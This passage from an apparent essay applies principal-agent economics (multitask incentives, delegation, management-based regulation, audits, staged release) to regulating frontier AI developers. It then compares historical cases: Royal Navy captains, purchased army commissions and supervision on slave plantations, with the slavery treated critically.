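where B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero. It can be negative even when the measured work is valuable. Holmström and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the agent can shift effort freely between tasks, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus at all.

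Suppose a developer willingly keeps 100 people on safety. Half work on raising its scores on official safety tests. The other half look for dangers the tests don't cover, which the regulator can't measure. Suppose the harm they prevent each year is worth $40,000 times the number of people in the first group times the number in the second, so neither group prevents any harm without the other. With 50 people in each, they prevent $100 million of harm a year.

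The regulator now rewards high test scores. The developer hires 20 more people, bringing its total to 120, and assigns 110 of them to the tests. It keeps the other 10 on the unmeasured work out of professional pride. Its measured effort has more than doubled, but it now prevents only $44 million of harm. Without that pride, it would assign all 120 people to the tests and prevent no harm.

Barzel's apple growers respond to rewards for redness in much the same way. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) gives a more recent example from the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

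Principals can use tools other than rewards. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer who can't measure important work should restrict what else employees can do with their time. A regulator could do something similar by requiring a fixed waiting period between training and launch, which would give a developer less reason to move safety staff onto the launch. Another solution is to assign easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people, with strong incentives for the first and weak ones for the second. For example, an outside laboratory could run the official tests under strict accuracy targets while the developer's own staff investigated without a target.

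The case for weak incentives depends on the agent doing some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. A developer that bears a tenth of the damage from an accident may do so little of this work that a strong reward for test scores would displace hardly any. Work on one task may also make the other easier. If the records that a developer keeps for the official tests help it investigate odd results, k is negative and the best reward is higher than B₁.

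### When nobody knows what work to order

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to tell developers what to do. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) examines how employers handle this problem, using the example of a hypothetical construction firm that knows how to do business in Canada but not in Armenia. The firm gives its Canadian manager instructions, checks that the manager follows them, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it can't tell good decisions from bad ones, so it lets the manager decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profits.

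In the formal model, an agent can work on one of several projects. The agent knows how much each would earn, but the principal knows only the average and the standard deviation, σ. The agent also gets a small private benefit, b, from one favourite project. If the principal checks only how hard the agent works and lets the agent choose the project, the agent works hard on the favourite. If the principal pays by results, the agent picks the most profitable project.

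With two projects that look the same in advance and normally distributed earnings, the better one earns σ/√π more than the average, or about 0.56σ. Let m be the extra cost of measuring results instead of effort. The principal should delegate and pay by results if

σ/√π > m + b/2.

If m is $10 million and b is $2 million, it is cheaper for the principal to assign a project and check the effort unless σ exceeds about $19.5 million. Below that level, the principal loses little by ordering the wrong project.

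Studies of pay fit this model better than the standard theory, in which greater risk should weaken incentives because employees dislike uncertain pay. Prendergast reports three studies of sharecroppers, and all three found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where farming was riskier. Three of five studies of franchising found more of it in riskier businesses, and the other two found no relationship. Of eleven studies of executives, three found stronger incentives where risk was greater, three found weaker ones, and five found no relationship.

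In Prendergast's model, a principal who doesn't know which project is best lets the agent choose and pays by results, because an agent with no stake in the results would pick its own favourite project. Even specialists disagree about which safety methods work for frontier AI, which seems to support leaving the choice to developers. But it would be hard to reward developers for results, because safety is difficult to measure and a clean record is only weak evidence of it.

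Prendergast also considers this problem, using the example of a surgeon who earns more when fewer patients die and so may avoid the riskiest patients. Colleagues would probably notice this in routine operations such as appendectomies, but experimental surgery has few guidelines for judging the surgeon's choices. If measures of results worsen quickly enough as uncertainty grows, the model's conclusion can reverse, and the principal should instead check effort in the most uncertain settings. The model alone therefore doesn't support delegation for AI catastrophes, where uncertainty is high and results are hard to measure.

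Prendergast suggests two compromises. When uncertainty is high and measures of results are poor, the best policy may be to monitor both effort and results, despite the expense. When uncertainty is moderate, the principal can rule out the least promising projects, let the agent choose among the others, and still check effort. A regulator could apply the second compromise by forbidding a few clearly unsafe practices and inspecting how thoroughly a developer applies the methods it chooses.

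### How much discretion to allow

Holmström began the formal study of delegation without payments in the 1980s. This approach suits a regulator better than a theory of bonuses does. A principal who knows less than the agent chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks one.

Suppose the right yearly spending on a type of safety work is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and only the developer knows the figure. The developer always wants to spend $20 million less than it should, and the loss to the public grows with the square of the error. The regulator's best policy is to require at least $20 million and let the developer choose any amount above that. This minimum forces the developer to spend more than it wants whenever the right amount is below $40 million, and it equals the average right amount in those cases.

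If the developer instead wants to spend $40 million too little, the best minimum is $40 million. If it wants to spend $50 million too little, the regulator should require $50 million, and the developer would never choose to spend more. If the right amount could be anything up to $200 million, the developer's private knowledge matters more, and even with the same $50 million bias it should be free to choose its own spending in half of all cases. The regulator should therefore allow more discretion the greater the developer's advantage in expertise and the closer its aims are to the public's. These rules require the regulator to observe spending accurately, and a developer could inflate its safety spending as easily as its safety headcount.

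A regulator can also make some permitted choices more troublesome than others. It might, for example, ask for a longer written justification from a developer that wants to shorten its testing. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study a principal who can't rely on payments but can attach paperwork to certain decisions. They treat the paperwork as pure waste and find that the best arrangement may still include it. The paperwork has a downside for the principal too, because the agent has to be willing to accept the whole arrangement.

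A regulator with legal authority may also have little control in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who doesn't understand a proposal usually approves it for fear of choosing something worse, which leaves real authority with the agent. This happens more often when the principal is overloaded or has little time. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, which would have given a regulator very little time to form an independent view.

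With formal authority, the principal's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of studying proposals, is

E × V + (1 − E) × e × a × V.

E is the chance that the principal learns enough to choose a plan independently, V is the value of that plan, and e is the chance that the agent finds a good plan to propose. How closely their aims agree is measured by a, the fraction of V that the principal gets from the agent's favourite plan.

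Suppose V is $100 million, a is 0.6, E is 10% and e is 80%. The public gains about $53 million. If the regulator hires experts and E rises to 30%, the gain rises to about $64 million, provided that the developer tries just as hard. But a developer that expects the regulator to overrule it has less reason to look for good plans. If e falls to 50%, the gain is only $51 million, slightly less than without the experts, even before counting their pay. When aims diverge more, so that a is 0.2, the same changes in E and e raise the gain from about $24 million to $37 million. A regulator should therefore be more willing to discourage a developer's initiative when that initiative mostly serves the developer.

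Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite plan does the principal at least some good, so it makes sense for the principal to approve it blindly. But some AI systems might do enormous harm, and a regulator that can't tell whether a proposed system is one of them may do better to refuse approval until it learns more.

### Where the models conflict

Under inspection theory, a regulator should set the largest penalty available, because raising a fine costs it nothing and lets it inspect less. Under the multitask model, it should set a weaker penalty if developers would meet the measured requirement by neglecting other work. The right choice may depend on the kind of safety work. Guarding model weights probably takes few people away from the search for unknown dangers, so a large penalty for poor security would do little damage elsewhere. Raising test scores needs the same researchers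 as that search, so a large penalty for low scores could draw them away from it.

The models also differ on whether payment by results suits complicated jobs. Holmström and Milgrom argue that it works poorly for a job with many parts, because some of them will go unmeasured. Prendergast notes that an agent with more options gains more from choosing well. The best of three projects earns about 0.85σ more than the average, compared with 0.56σ for the best of two. This makes payment by results more attractive, as long as a good overall measure of results exists. For frontier AI, which argument applies depends on whether anyone can build such a measure.

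Liability makes a firm pay according to the harm it causes, which depends partly on luck. In the lecture, Holmström argues instead that incentives should depend only on evidence about what the agent did. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the householder should pay a fixed amount after a burglary and the insurer should cover the rest. By the same reasoning, a theft of model weights is evidence of poor security, but the damage the thief does later may add no further evidence. The two approaches differ partly because Shavell assumes that firms don't mind risk, while Holmström assumes that agents do.

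In the simple inspection model, better information for the regulator has no downside. Aghion and Tirole find that a better-informed principal can reduce an agent's initiative, and that an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's may share less with a principal who can overrule it. If these findings apply to AI regulation, a regulator with more power to overrule developers might receive fewer candid reports from them.

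These models don't supply the numbers needed to settle the disagreements. With a $1.5 billion penalty and yearly inspections, for example, the developer does the $50 million of work if each inspection has a 4% chance of catching a lapse, but not if the chance is 2%. A regulator could estimate this chance by planting faults in a developer's systems and counting how many the inspectors find. It would be much harder to estimate how much unmeasured care a developer drops when test scores matter more.

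The regulator could ask developers for such figures, but Holmström's first job suggests that the figures might be unreliable. He collected data from the factories of a Finnish conglomerate for a model that would guide its investments. The managers were suspicious and wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. After some months he recommended abandoning the model, partly because he no longer trusted the data.

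## Choosing between rules on methods, results and management

A regulator that wants firms to do more about safety has to write a rule, and inspectors have to be able to check whether firms obey it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains which kind of rule suits which kind of industry. It uses cases from American programmes on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic chemicals, but the framework is general, and Coglianese has since applied it to AI.

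### Three stages and three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. Output includes what the firm sells and externalities such as pollution. The regulator ultimately wants to change the externalities, but it can intervene at any of the three stages.

Suppose a factory's workers breathe in solvent fumes. A rule on methods tells the factory how to act, for example by requiring a certain extractor fan. A rule on results limits how much solvent may be in the air and lets the factory decide how to stay within the limit. A rule on management makes the factory plan. It has to find out where fumes escape, write procedures, train its staff and check that the procedures work, but the regulator specifies neither the fan nor the limit. (Coglianese and Lazer call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation.)

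The regulator has to know what works in each factory to write a good rule on methods. The same fan may be wasteful in one factory and too weak in another, and once the law requires that fan, nobody gains much by inventing a better one. A rule on results avoids this problem, but only if the regulator can afford to measure the air. Pollution taxes and tradable permits need the same measurements. A rule on management doesn't require the regulator to know what works in each factory or to measure the air, but somebody still has to judge whether the factory's plan is good.

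### Why costly results and varied firms point to plans

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice between these rules on two conditions, because research and enforcement cost money. If both were free, any of the rules would work. The regulator could write perfect instructions for every factory and update them whenever technology changed.

The choice between rules on methods, results and management depends on two factors. The first is how cheaply the government can assess outputs, either directly or through a reliable proxy. For instance, it can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel burned, without using a detector. The second is how homogeneous the industry is. Fixed rules on methods are a poor fit unless most firms have similar operations at any given time and their technology stays fairly stable over the years.

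| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs cheap to assess | Rules on methods or results | Rules on results |
| Outputs costly to assess | Rules on methods | Rules on management |

Chemical safety belongs in the bottom right cell. Serious accidents are rare, and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, so the regulator can't easily judge results. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, one federal rule on accidental releases covered more than 15,000 sites with very different equipment, so the regulator couldn't prescribe methods either. But the staff at each site know which steps tend to go wrong, and a planning requirement is meant to use that knowledge.

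This is partly an argument by elimination. It shows where firms know more than the regulator, but not that they will use that knowledge for the public's benefit. Coglianese and Lazer add that a regulator can apply the table to each part of a problem separately, so one industry may need all three kinds of rule.

### Whether to require the plan, the action or both

A law can require a firm to write a plan, to carry out whatever plan it has, or to do both. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice from the firm's side. Let C be the cost of planning, and M the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only by planning. P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ the expected penalty for planning but not following through. A firm that has a plan will carry it out if

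M > −P₂.

Before that, the firm will plan only if its expected gain or loss afterwards, minus C, is better than paying P₁. What the law must require therefore depends on what the firm would do without penalties.

| | Carrying out the plan pays | Carrying out the plan doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile | No requirement needed | Require action |
| Planning doesn't look worthwhile | Require a plan | Require both |

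Suppose it costs an AI developer $5 million to study a possible fault, with a one in five chance of finding a fix that would save it $20 million. The expected saving is only $4 million, so the developer skips the study. If the law requires the study, the developer will adopt any such fix without further pressure. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the same incentive. Firms have to plan how to use less of them but don't have to follow the plan, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had planned.

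Requiring firms to fix the problems they find, without requiring them to look for problems, can discourage them from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering a $1 million saving through planning, so planning is worth $100,000 to it on average. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to take that measure at a cost of $2 million, the firm loses $100,000 on average and stops planning. A firm that plans anyway has a reason to hide what it found. An AI developer that must fix every danger it discovers would similarly have a reason not to look, unless the law also requires it to look and to show how it did so.

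Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the one where neither planning nor action is profitable. The developer in the earlier examples is in this position if it bears only a tenth of the damage from an accident. An open-ended investigation costs it $30 million and saves it $10 million, so M is −$20 million. The expected penalty for ignoring its plan therefore has to exceed $20 million. If planning costs another $5 million, the expected penalty for having no plan has to exceed $25 million, or the developer will prefer to have none.

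The developer could still spend $1 million on a plan that omits the investigation, follow it exactly and pay no penalty. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator can't evaluate planning, and that they won't carry out even good plans if planning is all the regulator can evaluate. When a firm's interests diverge this far from the public's, the regulator needs to see the data behind the plan, have the skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, and check what the firm does afterwards. A management rule then requires much of the same measurement as direct monitoring.

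If the law requires only "appropriate" procedures, inspectors can't enforce it consistently, but if it lists every procedure, it becomes a rule on methods and the firm loses its flexibility. Some agencies therefore keep the binding rule general and put the details in optional guidance.

The regulator also has to decide when to read the plans. Canada's fish inspectors approved plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which had fewer resources, read them during later inspections. Frontier AI would involve only a handful of plans, which would make advance approval more practical than it is for fish, but each plan would be much harder to judge.

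### Where frontier AI belongs in the table

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in the same category as chemical plants. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails on a road. They prefer a leash, which allows movement but works only while someone holds it. In practice, firms would have to document what each system is for and how it might fail, have people attack it during training to find weaknesses, monitor it after release, and open their records to regulators or auditors.

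AI systems and their uses vary widely. The same broad technology recommends films, screens for cancer and steers cars, and one catalogue lists more than 1,000 AI risks. A rule on methods can easily miss its target. If the law forbids developers to use race as an input, for example, a model may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. Rules on results are difficult for general-purpose models because the harmful outputs are too numerous to define or monitor.

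Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for narrow, well-understood problems. Regulators can give a car's AI-assisted brakes the same test as any other brakes, and the law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm. They also want stricter management rules for general-purpose models and for systems that have caused trouble before. These rules might include more frequent monitoring or advance approval of the firm's plan.

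Although AI has varied uses, a regulator of frontier AI deals with a few companies that do many of the same things. They train large general-purpose models, test them before release and use their strongest ones in-house. Most also want to protect their model weights from theft, though a rule requiring this would achieve little at exceptions such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. The largest developers are probably more alike than 15,000 chemical sites are, and a regulator could study each developer individually.

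Frontier AI fails the other part of the homogeneity test more clearly, because developers replace their models every few months. The main problem with rules on methods is therefore that they go out of date. A regulator that can revise its rules quickly could reduce this problem, which hardly arises for parts of the work that change slowly. For example, rules that limit who can copy model weights and require developers to log every attempt may stay useful through several generations of models.

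This suggests a different rule for each part of a developer's work. Rules on methods are suited to protecting model weights. Rules on results are suited to known dangers that can be tested for well, such as whether a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack. Rules on management are suited to finding unknown dangers and controlling models in internal use, where nobody can yet specify the right method or easily measure the result.

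### When the regulator should look

When people make the decisions, a regulator usually has to set general rules in advance or wait for the results. Gillis and colleagues point out that when an algorithm makes them, the regulator can also test the decision policy after training and before use, because it already exists by then. They distinguish the stage a rule governs from the time when the regulator checks compliance. If a rule covers how a firm trains a model, for instance, the regulator can inspect before release or only after something goes wrong.

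In their example, a lender chooses between a risky model that offers credit widely and a cautious one. The lender always earns more from the risky model. The regulator values the cautious model at 2 in any economy, and the risky one at 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, so it prefers the risky model only when the economy is good. One time in four, the training data show that the economy will certainly be bad. Otherwise, the economy has a two in three chance of being good. An audit of what the lender knew costs c.

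| Regulator's approach | Lender's choice | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 |
| Severe penalty after any bad outcome | Always cautious | 2 |
| Audit before every release | Risky only when the outlook is good | 2.75 − c |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | Risky only when the outlook is good | 2.75 − c/4 |

The severe penalty deters the lender from using the risky model even when that model is the better choice. An audit avoids this because it lets the regulator punish only bad decisions. Auditing only after bad outcomes is cheaper because they occur just a quarter of the time. With these numbers, a milder penalty without an audit would also work, but the regulator would have to set it at the right level.

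Like liability, auditing only after a bad outcome is weak when the harm would bankrupt the developer, so Gillis and colleagues recommend checking before release when later punishment is limited. Their model assumes that the regulator can find out what the firm knew. If the regulator sees only a summary in which the risky and cautious models look alike, it can't regulate the choice between them. An average safety score could have this flaw if it hid the one kind of request that made a model dangerous. A check before release may also come too late if the developer has used the model internally for months.

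Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason to check early: developers may honestly believe their products are safer than they are. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to its users, and the developer can charge them that full amount. The regulator expects the model to cause $300 million of harm to other people, while the developer expects $50 million. If the developer has to pay for any harm, it expects a $50 million profit and releases the model, although the regulator expects society to lose $200 million. Making the developer pay leads to the right decision when the developer and regulator have the same beliefs.

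In principle, the regulator could correct for optimism with a higher tax on more optimistic developers. But it can't observe their beliefs, and they would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy that doesn't depend on those beliefs. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the model to a group of test users, then approves or withdraws it based on what the test reveals. The best number of test users is

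κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ.

N is the population, and κ is the number of test users that would be certain to reveal new information about the risks. α, which is between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning depends on the size of the test. A small test is more informative when α is low. Λ is the expected future benefit per person of learning about the risks now, divided by the expected net harm of letting one more person use the model today.

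If N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of being informative. Doubling the expected net harm per test user halves Λ, which reduces the best test to 62,500 users and the chance to 25%. An optimistic developer would choose a larger test than the regulator would. Guerreiro and colleagues compare their policy to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group first, though Anthropic did so voluntarily.

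The model has a single developer and two periods, and it uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so the policy can be a bad one if those beliefs are wrong. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be reasonable for misinformation, but a single criminal among the test users could cause a disaster. The policy also requires that a release can be withdrawn, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. When release is irreversible, the regulator in the model can only allow it or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues add that making developers pay for harm works well when they know much more than the regulator and the two largely agree about the risks.

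### Which company the rule should bind

Many AI products pass through two companies, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular setting, such as a hospital. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models what happens when a minimum safety standard applies only to the specialist. In the model, the developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the companies share, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

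In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.38, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will still find it profitable to reach 0.38 alone. The developer's profit then rises from 0.1875 to 0.19, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety.

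The paper proves that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some standard below the unregulated level has this effect. The proof covers only standards that apply to the specialist alone. If the law instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies wouldn't reach this outcome just by promising to, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by adding less than it promised.

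These are rules on results, and the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly, as a single number. It also assumes that customers pay for all of the safety, which they wouldn't do for safety that protects strangers. The warning about whom to regulate may still apply to management rules. If a government demands safety plans from hospitals and banks that adapt an AI model but not from its developer, the developer may leave more of the safety work to them.

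### When plans become paperwork

The main objection to management-based rules, which Coglianese and Lazer take seriously, is that firms will produce documents instead of improving safety. A firm has little reason to list a hazard that is expensive to fix and that inspectors are unlikely to notice. These rules rely on firms' expertise to find hidden hazards, but those are also the hazards firms can most easily conceal. A regulator that knows too little to prescribe methods or measure results may also know too little to recognise good management.

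Their evidence from American fish processors is discouraging. Inspectors came once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply with it. More frequent visits don't solve the problem if inspectors lack the right skills. In meat plants, where inspectors were always present, they could check whether a plant followed its hazard plan but not whether the plan was sound.

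Coglianese and Lazer reply that an imperfect management rule can still be worth having, because the alternatives may be worse where nobody can measure results or prescribe a uniform method. Early figures showed less contamination and illness after the food rules took effect, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons don't rule out other causes. They also suggest stronger checks, including more frequent inspections, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the firm's data. Coglianese and Crum conclude that AI rules will also need audits of some kind. If private auditors do the work, the regulator has to watch them too, because they have a reason to please the firms that pay them.

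The reply is more convincing for frontier AI in one respect, since a regulator could watch a few developers much more closely than it could watch thousands of food plants. It would still need people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Comparing each plan with evidence that the developer didn't produce can help them do this. If outside testers keep finding serious dangers that are missing from a developer's plan, the regulator has grounds to reject the plan even if the developer followed every step of it.

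## Naval captains, army officers and enslaved workers

Navies, armies and plantations depended on people whom those in charge could not watch all the time. Economists have tested measurement-cost theory on all three. Barzel studied slavery, and his former student Douglas Allen studied the British navy and army. The cases are fairly good evidence of what those in charge did when watching people was difficult, but weaker evidence of how much difference their choices made.

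### Why the Admiralty could not judge a distant captain

In the age of sail, the Admiralty ran the Royal Navy from London and had no quick way to reach a captain at sea. A captain who missed the enemy could blame the wind, often truthfully. Panickssery's *Explaining British Naval Dominance During the Age of Sail* gives the example of Admiral Nelson's pursuit of a French and Spanish fleet in 1805. The fleet slipped out of Toulon in March. Nelson guessed it was heading for Egypt and sailed east, then crossed the Atlantic, searched the Caribbean and came back to Europe. He didn't fight it until October, at Trafalgar. An official who knew only that months had passed without a battle could not have told whether the commander was diligent or avoiding a fight.

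Captains had good reasons to avoid fights. They earned prize money, a share of the value of the ships they captured, and a merchant ship was a much safer target than a warship. In battle a captain stood on a raised, exposed deck. Nelson was standing on one when a French sniper killed him at Trafalgar. Every navy had trouble with captains who held back, and a third of the French fleet at Trafalgar never joined the fighting.

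Allen (2002) argues in *The British Navy Rules* that Britain won so often because its rules gave captains stronger reasons to fight than other navies' rules did.

### How the navy's rules worked together

Prize money made command of a ship extremely valuable, since capturing one rich merchant vessel could make a captain wealthy for life. But the navy had more officers than posts, and those ashore received half pay. A captain who lost his command therefore lost half his wage and any chance of a prize, and the Admiralty had others ready to replace him. Friedman explains in *History, Institutions and Economics* that seniority alone decided promotion above captain, but the Admiralty decided which officers received commands. Without having to prove cowardice in court, it could deny a bad captain a ship, or a fleet once he became an admiral. In peacetime, when good captains were plentiful, it could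 do so over a minor failing.

Prize money alone would have sent captains after merchant ships, so the navy also imposed a duty to fight. The Articles of War, its disciplinary code, required a captain to engage any enemy ship of roughly his own ship's size. They allowed a court martial to sentence to death anyone who held back through cowardice, negligence or disaffection. After the Battle of Minorca in 1756, a firing squad shot Admiral John Byng for failing to "do his utmost". Koyama (2012), reviewing Allen's later book on the subject, notes that this rigid rule was inefficient in principle, because a captain sometimes has good reason not to fight. But a court could check fairly easily whether a captain had fought, and would have struggled to check whether he had used good judgement.

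A court also needed witnesses. Lieutenants and the ship's master, who was responsible for navigation, had to keep detailed logs. The captain could not remove these officers. The Admiralty could compare their logs, which made it harder for a captain to claim falsely that the wind had been against him.

Battle tactics also made excuses less plausible. British fleets fought in a line, usually with the admiral near the middle, where he could see what the other captains did. They also tried to stay upwind of the enemy. A ship in that position leaned towards the enemy, which could put its lower gun ports under water, but its captain could hardly sail anywhere except towards the fight. The French preferred to stay downwind, where it was easier to escape.

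Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all captains are shirkers. A shirker fails to engage 80% of the time, and a willing captain fails 40% of the time because of the wind. One failure then raises the chance that a captain is a shirker from 50% to 67%. If starting upwind cuts a willing captain's failure rate to 10% and leaves a shirker's at 80%, one failure raises that chance to 89%. Failure is then stronger evidence of shirking, so the Admiralty punishes fewer willing captains by mistake.

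### What the navy's victories prove

According to Panickssery's summary of Allen's figures, enemy losses in single-ship actions during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) were seven times Britain's. Between 1793 and 1815, Britain captured or destroyed five ships for each one it lost. Among ships of the line, the largest warships, the ratio was 30 to one. By the 1800s, people expected a British ship to beat an opponent with 50% more guns and crew. Allen argues that better ships, training or equipment can't explain Britain's success. French ships were, if anything, slightly better by the end of the Seven Years' War, and navies copied each other's technology quickly.

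These ratios show that Britain won, but not that the rules were the reason. O'Brien and Duran (2010), in *Total Factor Productivity for the Royal Navy from Victory at Texal (1653)*, give more weight to money. Britain spent more on its navy than its rivals did, and more steadily, and it built the largest fleet in Europe. They call the case for the navy's superior efficiency unproven and think any advantage was probably small. Fleet size is a good explanation for who controlled the oceans, but a weaker one for who won single-ship actions. Still, a navy that spends more time at sea may have better crews, which would also help in single-ship actions.

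Allen's comparison with privateers is more informative than the ratios. Privateers were privately owned ships with a government licence to capture enemy vessels. They faced the same winds and distances as the navy, and their captains also profited from prizes, but they operated without the navy's rules. A privateer's owners wanted rich cargoes, so a captain who avoided warships and chased merchant ships was serving their interests. If distance and luck alone had made the rules necessary, privateers would have needed them too. The rules make more sense as a response to distance and luck combined with a conflict between the captains' aims and the navy's.

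The timing also fits. Steamships could move against the wind, which removed the captain's best excuse. The navy dropped most of these practices in the 19th century, and in the 1860s Parliament replaced the harsh Articles of War with a new disciplinary code. But many other things changed in the same decades, so the timing is weaker evidence than the privateers.

### Why army officers could buy their posts

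Army officers also profited from fighting, but most bought their posts. *The Institutional Revolution* (Langlois 2013), a review essay on Allen's 2011 book of the same name, compares an army commission to a taxi licence. Except at the highest ranks, an officer could sell his commission when he left. Its value came from the spoils of battle, so able men, who expected to fight well, had more reason to buy one. An officer who had bought in was a residual claimant, and he collected spoils by pursuing the enemy, which was also how the army won battles.

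Soldiers could plunder civilians instead of fighting, much as naval captains could chase merchant ships. The army banned plunder unrelated to battle, and Allen argues that senior officers could enforce the ban because fighting was more predictable and easier to observe on land than at sea. The army could therefore let officers keep their gains and supervise them mainly to prevent banned plunder.

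Readers of a 2005 blog post about Allen's navy paper also suggested a political explanation, that selling commissions kept the army in the hands of wealthy men, who had little wish to overthrow the government. An overthrow was a serious concern because Britain had fought a civil war in the previous century. The navy posed less of a threat at home. Both explanations could be true, and the difference between the army and navy isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

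The comparison still counts against a simple reading of measurement-cost theory, in which the people hardest to watch should have the most freedom. Captains were harder to watch than army officers but worked under stricter rules. The army gave its officers more autonomy because what profited them was closer to what the Crown wanted, and because it could police the main exception.

### Residual claims, patronage and bureaucracy

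Langlois finds three systems of control in Allen's book, each suited to different conditions.

| System | How it controls an official | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Residual claims | The official keeps the fees or spoils, and may have to buy the post | Results depend heavily on luck, but the official profits by doing what the ruler wants |
| Patronage built on trust | A patron appoints someone with a lot to lose and judges their conduct over many years | Results depend heavily on luck, and the official could profit by betraying the ruler |
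| Bureaucracy | Superiors directly monitor staff | Work is standardised and communication is cheap |

Patronage helps to explain why British aristocrats spent so much on remote estates, lavish parties and Latin lessons. These were valuable mainly to members of aristocratic society. An official who betrayed a patron risked expulsion from it, which would have wasted the spending. Allen calls such spending "hostage capital". It worked much like the deposits that economists have proposed for AI developers, except that the aristocrat had already spent the money.

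Real institutions mixed these systems. Naval officers needed a patron to get their posts, earned prizes as residual claimants, and worked under rules that subordinates helped enforce. Bureaucracy became practical for most public services only after the Industrial Revolution, when standard products, reliable clocks and faster communication made it easier to tell bad work from bad luck.

### Supervision on slave plantations

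Owners used violence to control enslaved workers, whom they held captive, whipped and could sell. They gave a worker some autonomy only when they expected to profit from it. The worker hadn't agreed to this arrangement and couldn't leave it, so its success for the owner doesn't count in its favour. The case is relevant here only because it shows how the cost of supervision affects the form of control.

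Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, first imagines an owner who can supervise for free. This owner would take everything a worker produced beyond what the worker needed to keep producing. Real supervision was expensive, so owners got less. Workers held back some effort, and owners sometimes found it cheaper to pay them for extra output than to watch them more closely.

Owners had to decide whether to check effort or results. Checking effort required someone to be there all the time. One traveller saw workers stop whenever the overseer rode to the far end of the line and start again when he turned back. Checking results required only a visit afterwards, but the owner had to check quality as well as quantity. On a rice plantation, women burning weeds off the fields usually had a set area to finish each day. After heavy rain made some ground much harder to burn than the rest,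 the owner could no longer set a sensible area, so he put them under a driver who watched them work. The driver made sure they burned the ground well, but they covered no more than a quarter of the usual area.

Many plantations gave everyone the same daily quota, even though some workers were much stronger than others. Barzel argues that quotas based on ability would have given workers a reason to hide their strength, which gained them nothing under a uniform quota. The strongest sometimes finished by two in the afternoon, while weaker workers could be driven to exhaustion, and some died. He also argues that even an owner who cared only about money might let this happen, because excusing weak workers would have encouraged others to pretend to be weak. Owners reduced the problem by grading people as quarter, half, three-quarter or full "hands" according to their physical capacity.

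Some owners gave up most supervision, letting enslaved people find paid work and look after themselves in return for a fixed yearly fee. The worker kept whatever was left, and the owner no longer had to measure effort. Most of those offered this arrangement accepted it eagerly, which Barzel takes as evidence that both sides gained from less supervision. But the owner kept legal ownership of the worker, which made the fee easier to collect.

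Other owners let enslaved people buy their freedom. If supervision had cost nothing, the price would have equalled everything the owner could extract over a lifetime, and paying it would have taken the rest of the person's working life. Some skilled workers paid within ten years, so owners must have expected to extract much less than these people could earn. In one case, the manager of an estate expected a man to earn it $150 a year, but in one year the man's wages came to $18 and his medical care cost $45. The manager offered him freedom for $400, less than three years of the expected earnings. The man soon paid it with overtime wages from a tobacco factory and some help from his brother.

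An owner known to let enslaved people buy their freedom gave them a reason to work badly so that their price would fall. The archdeacon of Barbados gave this as one reason for resistance to self-purchase. Few enslaved people in the United States bought their freedom, and state laws often discouraged it. Barzel suggests that large free Black communities would have made it easier for those still enslaved to escape.

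### Work that needs effort and work that needs care

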